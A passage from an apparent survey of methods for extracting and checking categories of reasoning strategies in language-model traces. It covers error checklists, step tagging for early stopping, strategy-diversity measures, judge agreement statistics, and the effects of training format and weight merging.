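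### Categories for errors

LOT tries to identify who wrote a trace. To improve a model, it is often more useful to know where its reasoning goes wrong. In *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Parupudi (2025) looked for kinds of reasoning that tend to fail. GPT-3.5-turbo, which is not a reasoning model, wrote step-by-step solutions to 1,000 school-level word problems from GSM8K and got 849 right.

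Parupudi embedded every sentence and grouped the embeddings with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for regions where points lie close together and leaves out isolated points. Unlike the procedure in the CoT Encyclopedia, it doesn't force every item into a group. GPT-4o-mini named the clusters, and each received a score:

correctness rate = sentences from correct solutions / all sentences in the cluster

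The rates ranged from 100% for "Calculating total cost of items" to 0% for "Calculating combinations with restrictions". Parupudi concludes that the model has mastered some skills but completely fails at closely related ones, as a human student would not.

The evidence for this is weak. The cluster with a rate of 0% has only 11 sentences, and a longer version of its name refers to combinations of toppings, so all 11 could come from one or two failed solutions to the same pizza problem. The significance test treats sentences as independent, although every sentence in a solution gets the same score. With more than 170 clusters, a few would also look unusual by chance. Names such as "Calculating current ages and differences" describe what a problem is about, as one would expect from clustering sentences by meaning.

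*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) builds its rubric, a checklist of errors, from failed traces only. A model first shortens each trace to the steps that influenced the answer. This removes abandoned ideas, so it would cut the false start in the Countdown trace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compares the shortened trace with the correct solution and writes a checklist item for each error, with a short description, a keyword and instructions for spotting the error elsewhere.

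A checklist for one subject has about 250 items, too many to check one by one, so the judge picks the keywords that fit a new trace and checks only the items under them. If any item applies, the trace counts as wrong. The judge with a checklist caught more of the wrong traces in programming, mathematics and chemical engineering than a judge without one. It also rejected more correct traces, because a model can make an error and still reach the right answer.

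The team then used the checklist as a reward in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics with three different rewards and measured its accuracy on 340 other problems:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5.5% |
| Judge without a checklist | 10.5% |
| Judge with the checklist | 15.2% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 16.1% |

The checklist came within about three problems of the reward based on correct answers, while using less than a fifth as many correct answers. This is a good test of the categories, because a checklist of irrelevant errors probably would not have improved training. The results are much weaker in programming, where the model solved 2 of 80 problems with the checklist and none without it.

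*Reasoning Jury* (2026) also builds a list of errors, but aims to cover all of them. A language model receives descriptions of errors made by three models, one batch at a time. It must keep every existing category word for word and may add a new one only when an error fits nowhere. The list stops growing when new batches contain no new kinds of error, whereas LOT's list can stop growing while obvious differences remain undescribed, as long as the classifier doesn't need them. The process produced 8 categories with 56 subcategories, although another run could produce somewhat different ones.

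### Tagging steps to stop early

A reasoning model often continues long after it has found the answer. *TRACES* uses step types to detect when this happens. The researchers drew their list of types from 100 traces that two reasoning models produced on MATH problems. To find out when a model first had the right answer, they interrupted it after every step and asked for its answer. Among traces that ended correctly, the model could give the right answer after a third of the steps on average.

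The types of step changed at that point. Before it, models spent more steps restating the problem and recalling definitions, which the researchers call constructive. Afterwards they spent more on verification and final conclusions, called evaluative. If C and E are the numbers of constructive and evaluative steps so far, the ratio to watch is:

R = C / (C + E)

Suppose a trace has four constructive steps followed by three evaluative ones. R falls from 1 to 4/7, or about 0.57. If R stays below a threshold of 0.6 for five steps in a row, generation stops and the model has to give its best answer within 100 tokens.

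GPT-4o-mini would take about a second to label each step, so the team trained BERT, a much smaller language model, to copy its labels. BERT only has to distinguish constructive, evaluative and other steps, so most of the 13 types in the original list don't separately affect the decision to stop.

On standard benchmarks, the method saved 20 to 50% of tokens with little loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a distilled 8-billion-parameter model used about 42% fewer tokens with the method and solved 79% of the problems. Two prompts telling the model to be brief saved about as many tokens, with slightly lower accuracies of 77.5% and 75.4%. On the harder BeyondAIME problems, the method lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 points, perhaps because checking is more likely to change the answer there.

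*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* also labels the parts of a trace by their purpose. It applies one list of actions to 3,376 traces from four programming tasks. Judge models record where the actions occur and in what order.

### Grouping solutions to one problem

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate while leaving it with fewer ways to solve a problem. To measure this, researchers need to categorize solutions by their mathematical idea. One AIME-24 problem, for example, gives the edge lengths of a tetrahedron as √41, √80 and √89, each occurring twice. A model can put the lengths into a standard determinant formula for the volume, or it can use the fact that 41 = 4² + 5², 80 = 4² + 8² and 89 = 5² + 8², so the tetrahedron fits inside a 4 × 5 × 8 box.

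Huang, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBalance*, found both solutions when they compared three training methods. GPT-5.5 summarised the strategy in each of 1,440 traces, then grouped the 16 summaries for each problem and training method. It did not know which method it was looking at or which answers were correct. If pₖ is the share of correct traces in group k, the diversity of strategies is:

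D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … )

D is the chance that two correct traces drawn at random use different strategies. If 14 of 16 correct traces share one strategy and the other two share another, D is about 0.22. FlowBalance, the team's own method, averaged 0.2194. GRPO, a widely used method that compares several attempts at each problem, averaged 0.1017. So even the model trained with FlowBalance used one dominant strategy for most problems. The figures come from one training run per method, and the team presents them only as a diagnostic.

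Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, use a similar two-stage procedure to evaluate their training method, EAPO, but their judge groups the summaries from all training methods together. A judge that groups each method's summaries separately, as in FlowBalance, may draw finer distinctions for one method than for another, which would look like a difference in diversity. Grouping all the summaries together also shows which strategies one method found and another missed.

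Yeo and colleagues define a method's strategy coverage as the share of known successful strategies that it finds. With 32 attempts per problem, EAPO reached 62.2%, compared with 51.6% for GRPO. A method can raise its coverage by solving more problems, so the team also compared the methods on 27 problems for which every method had produced 32 correct answers. EAPO used 2.42 strategies per problem and GRPO used 1.74. To check the grouping, they had Claude Opus 5.5 group the same summaries. The average adjusted Rand index between its groups and the original ones was 0.72, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This doesn't test the summaries, which came from a single model.

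The instructions for these summaries exclude much of what other methods extract. The judge must ignore verification and describe only the final approach, so a trace that tries three approaches and settles on the third is categorized the same way as one that uses the third from the start. The categories also apply to only one problem, since a strategy like enclosing a tetrahedron in a box can't be used on a probability question.

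Researchers who already know which strategies they want to compare don't need to extract categories. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) investigates whether training leads models to give up analytical derivation in favour of trying every possibility. The researchers described these two strategies directly to a judge model, which agreed with their own labels on 96 of 100 traces. For a narrow question like this, a fixed list is easier to check than extracted categories and misses little.

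### How the methods compare

| Method | What goes in | What a category is | What the method aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT Encyclopedia | Single traces | A pair of opposed strategies | A few criteria that summarise many |
| LOT | Pairs of traces with known sources | A feature that one model shows more | Correct prediction of the source |
| Parupudi | Single sentences | Sentences with similar meanings | Groups with high or low correctness |
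| Weir and colleagues | Failed traces and correct solutions | An error and how to spot it | Detection of wrong traces |
| *Reasoning Jury* | Descriptions of errors | A kind of error | A category for every error |
| *TRACES* | Steps of a trace | The purpose of a step | Fewer tokens at similar accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues, Yeo and colleagues | Summaries of solutions to one problem | A mathematical approach | A measure of diversity |

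These aims affect which rare strategies each method keeps. The CoT Encyclopedia tends to merge them into larger clusters, but LOT can keep one that helps to identify a model, such as Seed-Coder's use of Python functions. HDBSCAN may discard a rare kind of sentence as an isolated point, while *Reasoning Jury* can add a category for a single unusual error. A strategy may therefore be missing from a list partly because of the method, so its absence is poor evidence that the models never use it.

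## Whether the extracted labels are reliable

Researchers have checked extracted labels by asking people whether the labels make sense, comparing labels from different judges or runs, and testing whether the labels differ between models. Labels can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, a judge that called every trace "iterative" would be perfectly consistent, and people might well accept the label for most long traces, but the labels would not differ between models.

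### Do people find the labels sensible?

Lee and colleagues sampled 100 responses and gave 25 to each of four annotators, who answered four yes-or-no questions about each response:

- Are the raw criteria plausible?
- Do the final criteria sensibly summarise the raw ones?
- Is the analysis based on Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours relevant and reasonable?
- Is the analysis based on the final criteria relevant and reasonable?

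The annotators approved the analysis based on the four behaviours 51% of the time, and answered yes to the three questions about the CoT Encyclopedia 92 to 97% of the time. With 100 responses, the margin of error around 51% is about 10 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The same person judged both analyses of a response, so a strict annotator would have lowered both figures.

Each response had only one annotator, so we can't measure how often annotators would agree. They also judged only whether GPT-4o's labels were "reasonable", which is a weaker standard than "correct", and each yes covered all six labels at once. An annotator who accepted "bottom-up" for a trace might have accepted "top-down" too, if GPT-4o had argued for it. A stricter test would have people choose the labels without seeing GPT-4o's, as Li, Fan and colleagues did for their 7,067 sentences.

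On MATH-500, GPT-4o labelled 87 to 90% of each reasoning model's responses "inductive". But solving a competition problem mostly involves applying known rules to a particular case, which is the definition of the opposite label, "deductive". Most of these labels are probably wrong, unless GPT-4o's rubric stretched the meaning of "inductive" or the preprint's table has the two labels swapped.

The low score for the four behaviours is also hard to interpret. The judge found verification in only 25 to 30% of responses across all models and benchmarks, and backward chaining in 68 to 74%. The verification figure looks far too low, because Zoumpoulidi and colleagues classed nearly a fifth of all reasoning steps as checking or judging, so nearly all long traces should contain at least one check. If the judge missed many checks, the annotators were right to reject its analysis, but the problem was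 the labelling rather than the list of behaviours.

### Would another judge choose the same label?

Two judges can agree on most traces simply because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of traces on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Suppose two judges each label 5 traces out of 100 "immediate" and the rest "iterative", but only one trace gets "immediate" from both judges. They agree on 92 traces. By chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Judges can therefore agree on 92% of traces but rarely agree on which ones are "immediate".

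This concern is realistic for the CoT Encyclopedia because GPT-4o rarely chose "immediate" on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4o was the only judge, so there is no kappa for any of the six criteria.

Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Cube*, did compare a judge with people, on a more specialised task. They trained a small Qwen3 model to help solve satisfiability problems. The goal in these problems is to find whether some combination of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. At each step, the model writes one to three sentences of reasoning and then picks a variable. A program splits the formula into two simpler ones, setting that variable to true in one and false in the other.

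Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 388 of these short traces using a list of known strategies, such as picking the variable that appears most often. Two experts then labelled the same random sample of 50 traces. Kappa was 0.45 and 0.48 between Claude and the two experts, and 0.37 between the experts themselves. The team concludes that Claude performs within the range of human disagreement.

The labellers disagree enough to change the findings. One expert named variable frequency as the main strategy in 16 of the 50 traces (32%), the other in 21 (42%) and Claude in 24 (48%). Claude's agreement with the experts may also be slightly inflated, because its instructions included five worked examples from traces on which both experts had agreed, and these may have been among the 50.

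Erata and colleagues attribute the moderate agreement to traces that mention several strategies. The judge has to name one as the main strategy, much as GPT-4o has to place a mixed trace on one side of a criterion. Judges seem more reliable when they label the purpose of a single step, for which Zoumpoulidi and colleagues reported kappas of about 0.9.

### Would another judge form the same groups?

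Kappa requires both judges to use the same list of labels. When each judge forms its own groups, as in Yeo and colleagues' study of solution strategies, the groups have no shared names. The adjusted Rand index doesn't need shared names because it measures whether the judges agree on which pairs of items belong together.

Let A be the number of pairs that the first judge puts together, B the number that the second judge puts together, S the number that both put together, and T the total number of pairs. By chance, the judges would both put together about AB/T pairs. The index is:

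ARI = (S − AB/T) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/T)

The scale runs from about 0 (chance) to 1 (identical groups), and slightly negative values are possible.

Suppose two judges each group six solutions to one problem, which make 15 pairs. The first judge forms two groups of three, so A = 3 + 3 = 6. The second judge agrees but puts the sixth solution in its own group, so B = 3 + 1 = 4. Both judges group the same four pairs together, so S = 4. The chance level is 6 × 4 / 15 = 1.6, and the index is (4 − 1.6) / (5 − 1.6), or about 0.71.

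Yeo and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.72 between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which they rightly call substantial. The test was fairly large, with 123 problems and 224 summaries per problem, 32 from each of seven versions of a model. The judges could still have disagreed badly on some problems, because 0.72 is only an average.

The index also gives little weight to rare strategies, because large groups contain most of the pairs. Suppose both judges put 18 of 32 solutions in one group and 10 in another, but the first judge treats the remaining four as one strategy and the second treats them as four different ones. The index is 0.97, even though the first judge found three strategies and the second found six.

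Strategy coverage counts every successful strategy once, however rare it is. EAPO's coverage was only 3.3 points above its closest competitor's. The judges didn't know which method had produced which summary, so they are unlikely to have favoured one, but a judge that split rare strategies more finely could still change EAPO's lead.

### Would another run find the same categories?

The judge model also introduces randomness, because it can give different answers for the same text. Chen and colleagues tested this by running LOT five times on traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the programming questions in CRUXEval. Of the 17 themes, 16 appeared in more than one run.

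During the first five updates to the lists, many features had appeared in only one or two runs. Most appeared in four runs only after the sixth update, so stopping early could have produced a rather different list each time. The final classifiers had similar accuracies, averaging 97.2% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

This is good evidence that LOT's themes are repeatable for these two models. The models are very easy to tell apart, though, and the lists may vary more for models that are closely related. The test also compares only the names and definitions of features. Two runs could both include "verification" and still disagree about which traces contain it. Labeling the same traces with each run's list would show whether they disagree. Similar accuracies don't show that the runs agree, because different sets of features can identify a model equally well.

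Lee and colleagues report no comparable test of the CoT Encyclopedia, but two tables in their preprint may unintentionally provide one. Both are presented as comparing QwQ and s1.1 on the same safety benchmarks with the same seven criteria, yet 41% of s1.1's XSTest responses have the label "parallel" in one table and 71% in the other. The second table is probably mislabelled and shows the two ordinary Qwen models. If both tables are correctly labelled, the method is very unstable.

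### Are there real groups to find?

Clustering algorithms return groups even when the data don't fall into any. The silhouette score, which can be at most 1, can help detect this. A score above 0.5 usually indicates well-separated groups.

Erata and colleagues used this score to test whether their model's traces fall naturally into strategies. They took 2,000 traces from five runs, replaced all the numbers with a placeholder, and represented each trace by how often it used particular words and pairs of words. They then divided the traces into groups, trying every number of groups from 3 to 10. The best average score was only 0.088, for ten groups. A trace with this score is, on average, about 9% closer to the other members of its own group than to the members of the nearest other group.

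The groups that did emerge reflected differences in vocabulary. One contained phrases such as "clause frequency", another contained "positive" and "negative", and a third contained "setting true". Each group included traces from all five runs, so the differences were not specific to any one run. The team advises treating its strategy counts as coarse descriptions, not precise labels.

Longer traces might separate better, since a strategy is hard to see in one to three sentences. Embeddings might also work better than word counts, and more than ten groups, the most the team tried, could have scored better. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the criteria in the CoT Encyclopedia cluster, but it does show that even the best-scoring number of groups can have a very low silhouette score. Without the score for Lee and colleagues' six groups, nobody can tell whether the raw criteria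 form distinct groups or are spread almost evenly, with six as the least bad way to divide them.

### Do the labels show differences between models?

Lee and colleagues argue that their six criteria reveal differences between models that the four behaviours miss. For each criterion, they compare the share of responses on side B in two models and express the gap as an effect size. They call it Cohen's d, but the published values match the formula for Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

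h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

On GPQA-Diamond, for example, GPT-4o labelled 15.2% of the R1 distilled model's responses "broad", compared with 7.1% of s1.1's:

2 arcsin √0.152 − 2 arcsin √0.071 ≈ 0.80 − 0.54 = 0.26

The sign of an effect shows only which model has the higher share. The team treats an effect of around 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 or more as large.

A significance test mainly shows whether chance could explain a gap, so it is useful to report an effect size as well. MMLU-Redux has about 3,000 questions, enough to make even a trivial gap significant. QwQ's responses were "broad" 24.6% of the time and s1.1's 28.4%. This difference is highly significant, but its effect size is only 0.09.

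The effect-size formula gives more weight to gaps near 0 or 100%, so a few labels can produce a sizeable effect. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o labelled 15 of the distilled model's responses (7.6%) "immediate", compared with 2 of s1.1's (1.0%), which gives an effect size of 0.36. If it had given three more of s1.1's responses this label, the effect size would have fallen to 0.24.

These are the largest effects for each pair of models across the three problem-solving benchmarks, ignoring the sign and correcting one error in the preprint:

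| Models compared | Six criteria | Four behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled model and QwQ | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| R1 distilled model and s1.1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| QwQ and s1.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The preprint's comparison of QwQ and s1.1 contains an error. It gives the share of "immediate" responses on MATH-500 as 14.4% for QwQ and 4.3% for s1.1, with an effect size of 0.35. These figures repeat the last row of the previous table, which compares the distilled model with QwQ. According to the other tables, the correct shares are 4.3% for QwQ and 2.8% for s1.1, which gives an effect size of about 0.08. The caption cites 0.35 as evidence of substantial differences between the two models, but with the corrected figure, no effect size in the comparison exceeds 0.09.

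The six criteria therefore distinguish the R1 distilled model from the other two, but they barely distinguish QwQ from s1.1, and for that pair they do no better than the four behaviours. Even the largest effect, 0.46 on MATH-500, is only moderate. On that dataset, 55.6% of the distilled model's responses were "broad", compared with 33.2% of QwQ's. Someone who used this label alone to guess which of the two models wrote a response would be right about 61% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

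The comparison also puts the four behaviours at some disadvantage, because the team recorded only whether each one occurred. Chen and colleagues found that counting the same behaviours can distinguish models much better.

The reported effects are much larger on the safety benchmarks, but some of the figures look wrong. On XSTest, the label "censorship" applies to 12.1% of the distilled model's responses, 68.2% of s1.1's and 69.5% of QwQ's. On WildGuard, it applies to only 3.4% of s1.1's responses and 8.4% of QwQ's, even though WildGuard includes many harmful requests and one would expect models to hold back more on those.

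The 68.2% also matches s1.1's figure in the same row of the GPQA-Diamond table, although that row covers an unrelated criterion. In the row above, both s1.1 and QwQ have the same figures on XSTest as on GPQA-Diamond. This could be a coincidence, but another copying error seems more likely. The effects above 1 for "censorship" are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

### What labelling errors do to a comparison

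Suppose a judge picks the wrong side of a criterion for 20% of traces, whichever model wrote them and whichever side is correct. If 60% of one model's traces and 40% of another's are truly "broad", the judge will report 56% and 44%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. Random errors like these can't explain why the distilled model stands out, but they could hide some differences between QwQ and s1.1.

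Labeling errors are more of a problem when they depend on which model wrote the trace, because they can make models seem to differ when they don't. For instance, a judge might take every "Wait" as a sign of an iterative approach. A model that used the word often would then seem more iterative than one that reconsidered just as much in other words. A second judge that made the same mistake would agree with the first, so kappa could be high even though the labels were wrong. It would be better to compare the judge's labels with human labels, or to test whether they stay the same when researchers reword a trace without changing its strategy.

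GPT-4o's labels make s1.1 look much more similar to QwQ than to the R1 distilled model, which is unexpected because s1.1 and the distilled model both learned from R1's traces. The pattern may reflect a real effect of how the models were trained, or GPT-4o may have mislabeled a difference in style as a difference in strategy.

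## How training data and model size shape strategies

Comparing finished models can show that their strategies differ, but rarely why. For example, QwQ and the R1 distilled model differ in both training data and training method, and either could explain differences in their strategy labels. Lee and colleagues therefore trained their own models and varied one property of the training data at a time.

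They started from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model and trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model made three attempts at each problem, and each earned 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Every training set had 100,000 examples. There were two comparisons:

- For format, one model trained on free-form maths problems from a collection called NuminaMath. Another trained on NuminaMath problems in multiple-choice form, for which GPT-4o supplied four wrong options each.
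- For domain, one model trained on the multiple-choice maths problems and another on multiple-choice science and common-sense questions.

The domain comparison uses only multiple-choice questions because a program has to check the answers, and a free-form answer to a knowledge question can be right without matching the reference answer. The comparison therefore can't show whether domain matters more for free-form questions.

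### Multiple-choice and free-form training

The table gives the percentage of responses with each label. The first number in each cell is for the model trained on multiple-choice problems, and the second is for the model trained on free-form problems.

| Label | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 63.9 / 46.3 | 39.5 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 13.1 |
| Broad | 74.8 / 76.7 | 48.6 / 48.3 | 85.9 / 32.9 |
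| Deductive | 54.8 / 38.8 | 27.5 / 76.8 | 81.9 / 14.1 |
| Parallel | 27.0 / 51.7 | 38.3 / 50.5 | 2 / 34.8 |
| Hypothesis-driven | 39.6 / 38.4 | 66.9 / 34.5 | 13.7 / 52.2 |
| Immediate | 21.0 / 12.7 | 48.8 / 60.4 | 11.4 / 38.5 |

For "parallel" on MATH-500, the preprint prints 0.02 rather than 2, but the effect size beside it fits 2%.

The effects on MATH-500 range from 0.65 to 1.58, far larger than any difference between the three 32-billion-parameter models on these criteria. The largest effect on GPQA-Diamond is 0.51. MATH-500 is the only one of the three benchmarks without answer options, so its format differs from the questions the multiple-choice model had just been trained on, which may explain part of the gap.

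The direction of the effect depends on the benchmark. The model trained on multiple choice was much more "deductive" than the other on MATH-500 and much less so on MMLU-Redux. "Parallel" is the only label that the same model received more often on all three benchmarks. So if the labels are right, training format changes how a model reasons but doesn't give it one strategy that it uses everywhere.

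### Depth-first and breadth-first search

Lee and colleagues compare the model trained on multiple choice to breadth-first search, which looks at every branch on one level of a tree before going deeper. They compare the model trained on free-form problems to depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another. In their account, answer options encourage the multiple-choice model to weigh several approaches early on. The free-form model has no such cues, so it pursues one approach and keeps checking it. On the open-ended requests of Arena-Hard, the free-form model wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 times for the multiple-choice model.

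The labels only partly fit this account. The model trained on multiple choice was much "broader" on MATH-500, but the two models were about equal on the other benchmarks. "Parallel" should be the clearest sign of breadth-first search, yet the supposedly depth-first model received it more often on every benchmark.

The comparison with search is based mainly on two pairs of Arena-Hard answers. In one pair, the prompt is a programming problem about dividing toys fairly between two children. The model trained on multiple choice repeatedly starts over with a new approach, which is arguably depth-first search with backtracking. The other model stays within a single framework but keeps interrupting itself. Neither finds a correct test for fairness.

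The other request concerns an error message from SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The message contains "kex", short for key exchange. The model trained on multiple choice mistakes KEX for a blockchain protocol, and the other model discusses code that the user never supplied. The analysis printed with the answers still describes the first answer as "structured and relevant", which suggests that the judge was responding to its tidy format.

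Length may also explain some of the difference, since the free-form model writes longer answers, which leave more room for "wait". In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), reinforcement learning that shortened a model's responses to AIME-24 problems also cut backtracking from over 30% of the labelled behaviours to just above 10%. Multiple-choice training could have a similar effect, since guessing among five options takes few tokens and is right a fifth of the time. Comparing answers of similar length would show how much of the format effect is not due to length.

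*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turned open-ended tasks into choices between two complete answers, and training on these choices alone substantially improved a model's reasoning on open-ended tasks. Multiple choice is therefore not necessarily the worse format for training, and Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the format to suit the task.

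### Is format really more important than domain?

Lee and colleagues report that domain effects are consistently below 0.2. The largest effect on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux is 0.14, but their table also lists effects of 0.37 and 0.44 on MATH-500. Those two come from a copying error. All six p-values and effect sizes in the MATH-500 rows are identical to those in an earlier table comparing the 32-billion-parameter distilled model with s1.1. The MATH-500 percentages for the maths-trained model are also copied, from its MMLU-Redux results.

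Recomputing the MATH-500 effects from the printed percentages gives no value above 0.07. This doesn't make the result reliable, because half of those percentages are suspect.

The MMLU-Redux rows may be wrong too. They list a p-value of 0.03 for a gap between 38.6% and 45.5%, but with about 3,000 questions, a gap that size would have a p-value below one in a million. All six p-values are close to what 500 responses per model would produce, so these could be mislabeled MATH-500 results, or the team may have tested only a sample of MMLU-Redux.

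A larger problem is that the format and domain tables are inconsistent. Both experiments include a model trained on the multiple-choice version of NuminaMath, so its figures should be the same, or nearly so, in both tables. On MATH-500, its responses are 84.1% bottom-up in the format table but 41.2% in the domain table. Copying can't explain all of the mismatches, because on GPQA-Diamond, where nothing looks copied, the share of "immediate" responses is 21.0% in one table and 40.4% in the other. That difference is an effect of 0.43, larger than five of the six format effects on the same benchmark.

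If both tables describe one model, at least one of them is wrong. If they describe two training runs, repeating a run can change the labels about as much as changing the format does, at least on GPQA-Diamond. Lee and colleagues report no repeat runs that would show which explanation is right.

The headline result, the largest format effect, falls from 1.58 to 0.65 if the table that gives 41.2% is used instead of the one that gives 84.1%. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model was 37% bottom-up on MATH-500, and the 7-billion-parameter model probably started from a similar figure. Depending on the table, multiple-choice training therefore either more than doubled the share of bottom-up responses or hardly changed it.

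Lee and colleagues repeat in the abstract of the ICLR version that format affects reasoning far more than domain does. Other evidence suggests that domain can matter. For example, Seed-Coder tends to write Python for maths problems, though Chen and colleagues did not train the models themselves and can't rule out other causes. A comparison based on the six criteria would miss this tendency because none of them describes it.

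*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, although it measures length rather than strategy. The researchers trained models with a reward model, a network that scores answers, and varied the prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, average response length ranged from 400 tokens after training on maths prompts to 729 after training on chat prompts. On MATH-500, every run stayed between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the starting model's 466. Chat prompts differ from maths prompts in both subject and openness, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of subject. It does show that how much a change in training data appears to matter can depend on the benchmark.

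It seems likely that the format of the training data has some effect, given the large gaps on MATH-500 and in the use of "wait". Showing that format has a larger effect than domain would require a corrected table and repeated runs.

### Mixing strategies by averaging weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Two models with the same architecture can be merged by averaging each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other:

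θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_MC + λ θ_FF

Here θ_MC and θ_FF are the weights after multiple-choice and free-form training, and λ is the free-form model's share in the merged model. If a weight is 0.20 in the multiple-choice model and 0.60 in the free-form model, then λ = 0.25 gives a merged weight of 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30. The merged model needs no further training.

As Lee and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1, the share of bottom-up responses on MATH-500 fell steadily from nearly 85% to about 15%. The changes were more moderate on GPQA-Diamond, and on MMLU-Redux several criteria crossed over at around λ = 0.5.

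Lee and colleagues conclude that merging can produce "precise reasoning strategy combinations". This overstates the control merging offers, because λ is a single setting that changes all six criteria at once. On MATH-500, moving from the multiple-choice model to the free-form one makes the merged model less bottom-up, but also less broad and less deductive. On MMLU-Redux, the same change raises the bottom-up share from 39.5% to 59.2%. They also don't report how accurate the merged models were.

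Each response has to be either bottom-up or top-down. The average over 500 problems can still fall gradually if the model switches abruptly on each one, as long as the switches happen at different values of λ, so a smooth curve also doesn't mean that individual traces become intermediate.

The usual explanation for why averaging two models' weights can produce a working model is mode connectivity, the finding that models fine-tuned from the same starting point often lie in one broad region of weights where performance stays good. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses this to argue that a merged model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is at most slightly above that of the worse original. The argument depends on mode connectivity holding for models that reason in very different ways. It also concerns only loss, and two models with equal loss can use different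 strategies.

*The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by merging two pairs of Qwen3 models. Each pair had one model that writes long chains of thought and one that answers directly. The weights differed by 7.9% between the smaller models and 3.8% between the larger ones, relative to the total size of the weights, compared with only about 0.6% in two successful earlier merges of other models. Averaging still worked, and token use and accuracy on hard maths problems generally rose with the reasoning model's share of the average.

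In some ranges of the ratio, a slight change shifted the models' behaviour substantially. Lan and colleagues measured accuracy and length rather than strategies, but their result is a reason to test several ratios before relying on one. Lee and colleagues' two models share a recent starting point and had only one pass of further training, so they may be easier to merge.

### Does model size change strategy?

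Lee and colleagues also compared distilled R1 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their labels were very similar on all three problem-solving benchmarks, with most effects below 0.1. They conclude that models in one family keep largely the same strategies whatever their size. However, LOT, which looks for features that separate two models, told apart traces from the smallest and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with 80 to 93% accuracy.

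The six criteria could not have come close to this accuracy. If two models differ by an effect size of 0.1 on each of six independent criteria, the best possible guess about which one wrote a trace is right only about 55% of the time. Either model size matters less among the distilled models, or the criteria don't measure what changes with it.

The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters, less than half as many as the smallest distilled model, and LOT was less accurate when the models were closer in size. Distillation alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two families, because the smaller Qwen3 models also learned from a larger one, Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues make no causal claim about size, since the models may differ in other aspects of their training.

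LOT also has an advantage because it keeps adding features until it can distinguish the models. But this accounts for only part of its accuracy, since Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours, which weren't chosen to distinguish Qwen3 models, were only about 12 points less accurate on average.

The last factor, the coarseness of the criteria, is probably the most important. Many of the differences that LOT found, such as the smaller models repeatedly going over the same information, concern how well a model carries out a strategy. A model that works top-down but keeps repeating itself would get the same Analytical Perspective label as one that works top-down successfully.

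There is some evidence of hidden differences within the distilled R1 family. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) represented each line of a trace by its average activations and clustered these into 200 groups. Some groups corresponded to simple operations such as multiplication, and one to remarks beginning with "Wait". They then drew a graph for each trace, connecting the groups in the order the model visited them. A cycle in the graph means the model left a group and later returned to it. The diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between any two groups the graph connects.

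Across distilled models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, cycles were most common at 14 billion and the diameter was largest at 32 billion. Minegishi and colleagues interpret a larger diameter as broader exploration, but they measure distances within each model's own activations, which makes comparisons between sizes less reliable. Larger models' activations are longer lists of numbers, and the distances between them can be greater for reasons unrelated to strategy. Cycles are less affected by this problem, but a longer trace has more chances to return to an earlier group.

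Applying LOT to the distilled models and the six criteria to the Qwen3 models would separate the effect of the model family from the effect of the method.

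## Predicting strategies and outcomes

The labels discussed so far describe traces that a model has already written. To make a prediction, researchers have only the question, or the question and the opening of a trace. They try to predict three different things, where P(X | Y) means the probability of X given Y:

- the strategy the model will use, from P(strategy | question)
- the strategy that would succeed, which is the one with the highest P(correct | question, strategy)
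- the answer the model will reach, from P(answer | question, start of the trace)

A model can habitually use a strategy that often fails, so it is possible to predict a model's strategy without knowing which one it should use. Work on the CoT Encyclopedia sometimes doesn't clearly separate the two.

### Similar questions, similar strategies

Lee and colleagues first checked whether a question carries any information about the strategy a model uses to answer it. They took the three reasoning models' correct responses to the problem-solving benchmarks, embedded the questions and the strategies, and compared them in pairs. Similar questions tended to go with similar strategies. The similarity of two questions accounted for about 40% of the variation in how similar their strategies were (R² = 0.405, a correlation of 0.64). Strategies also varied less among pairs of very similar questions.

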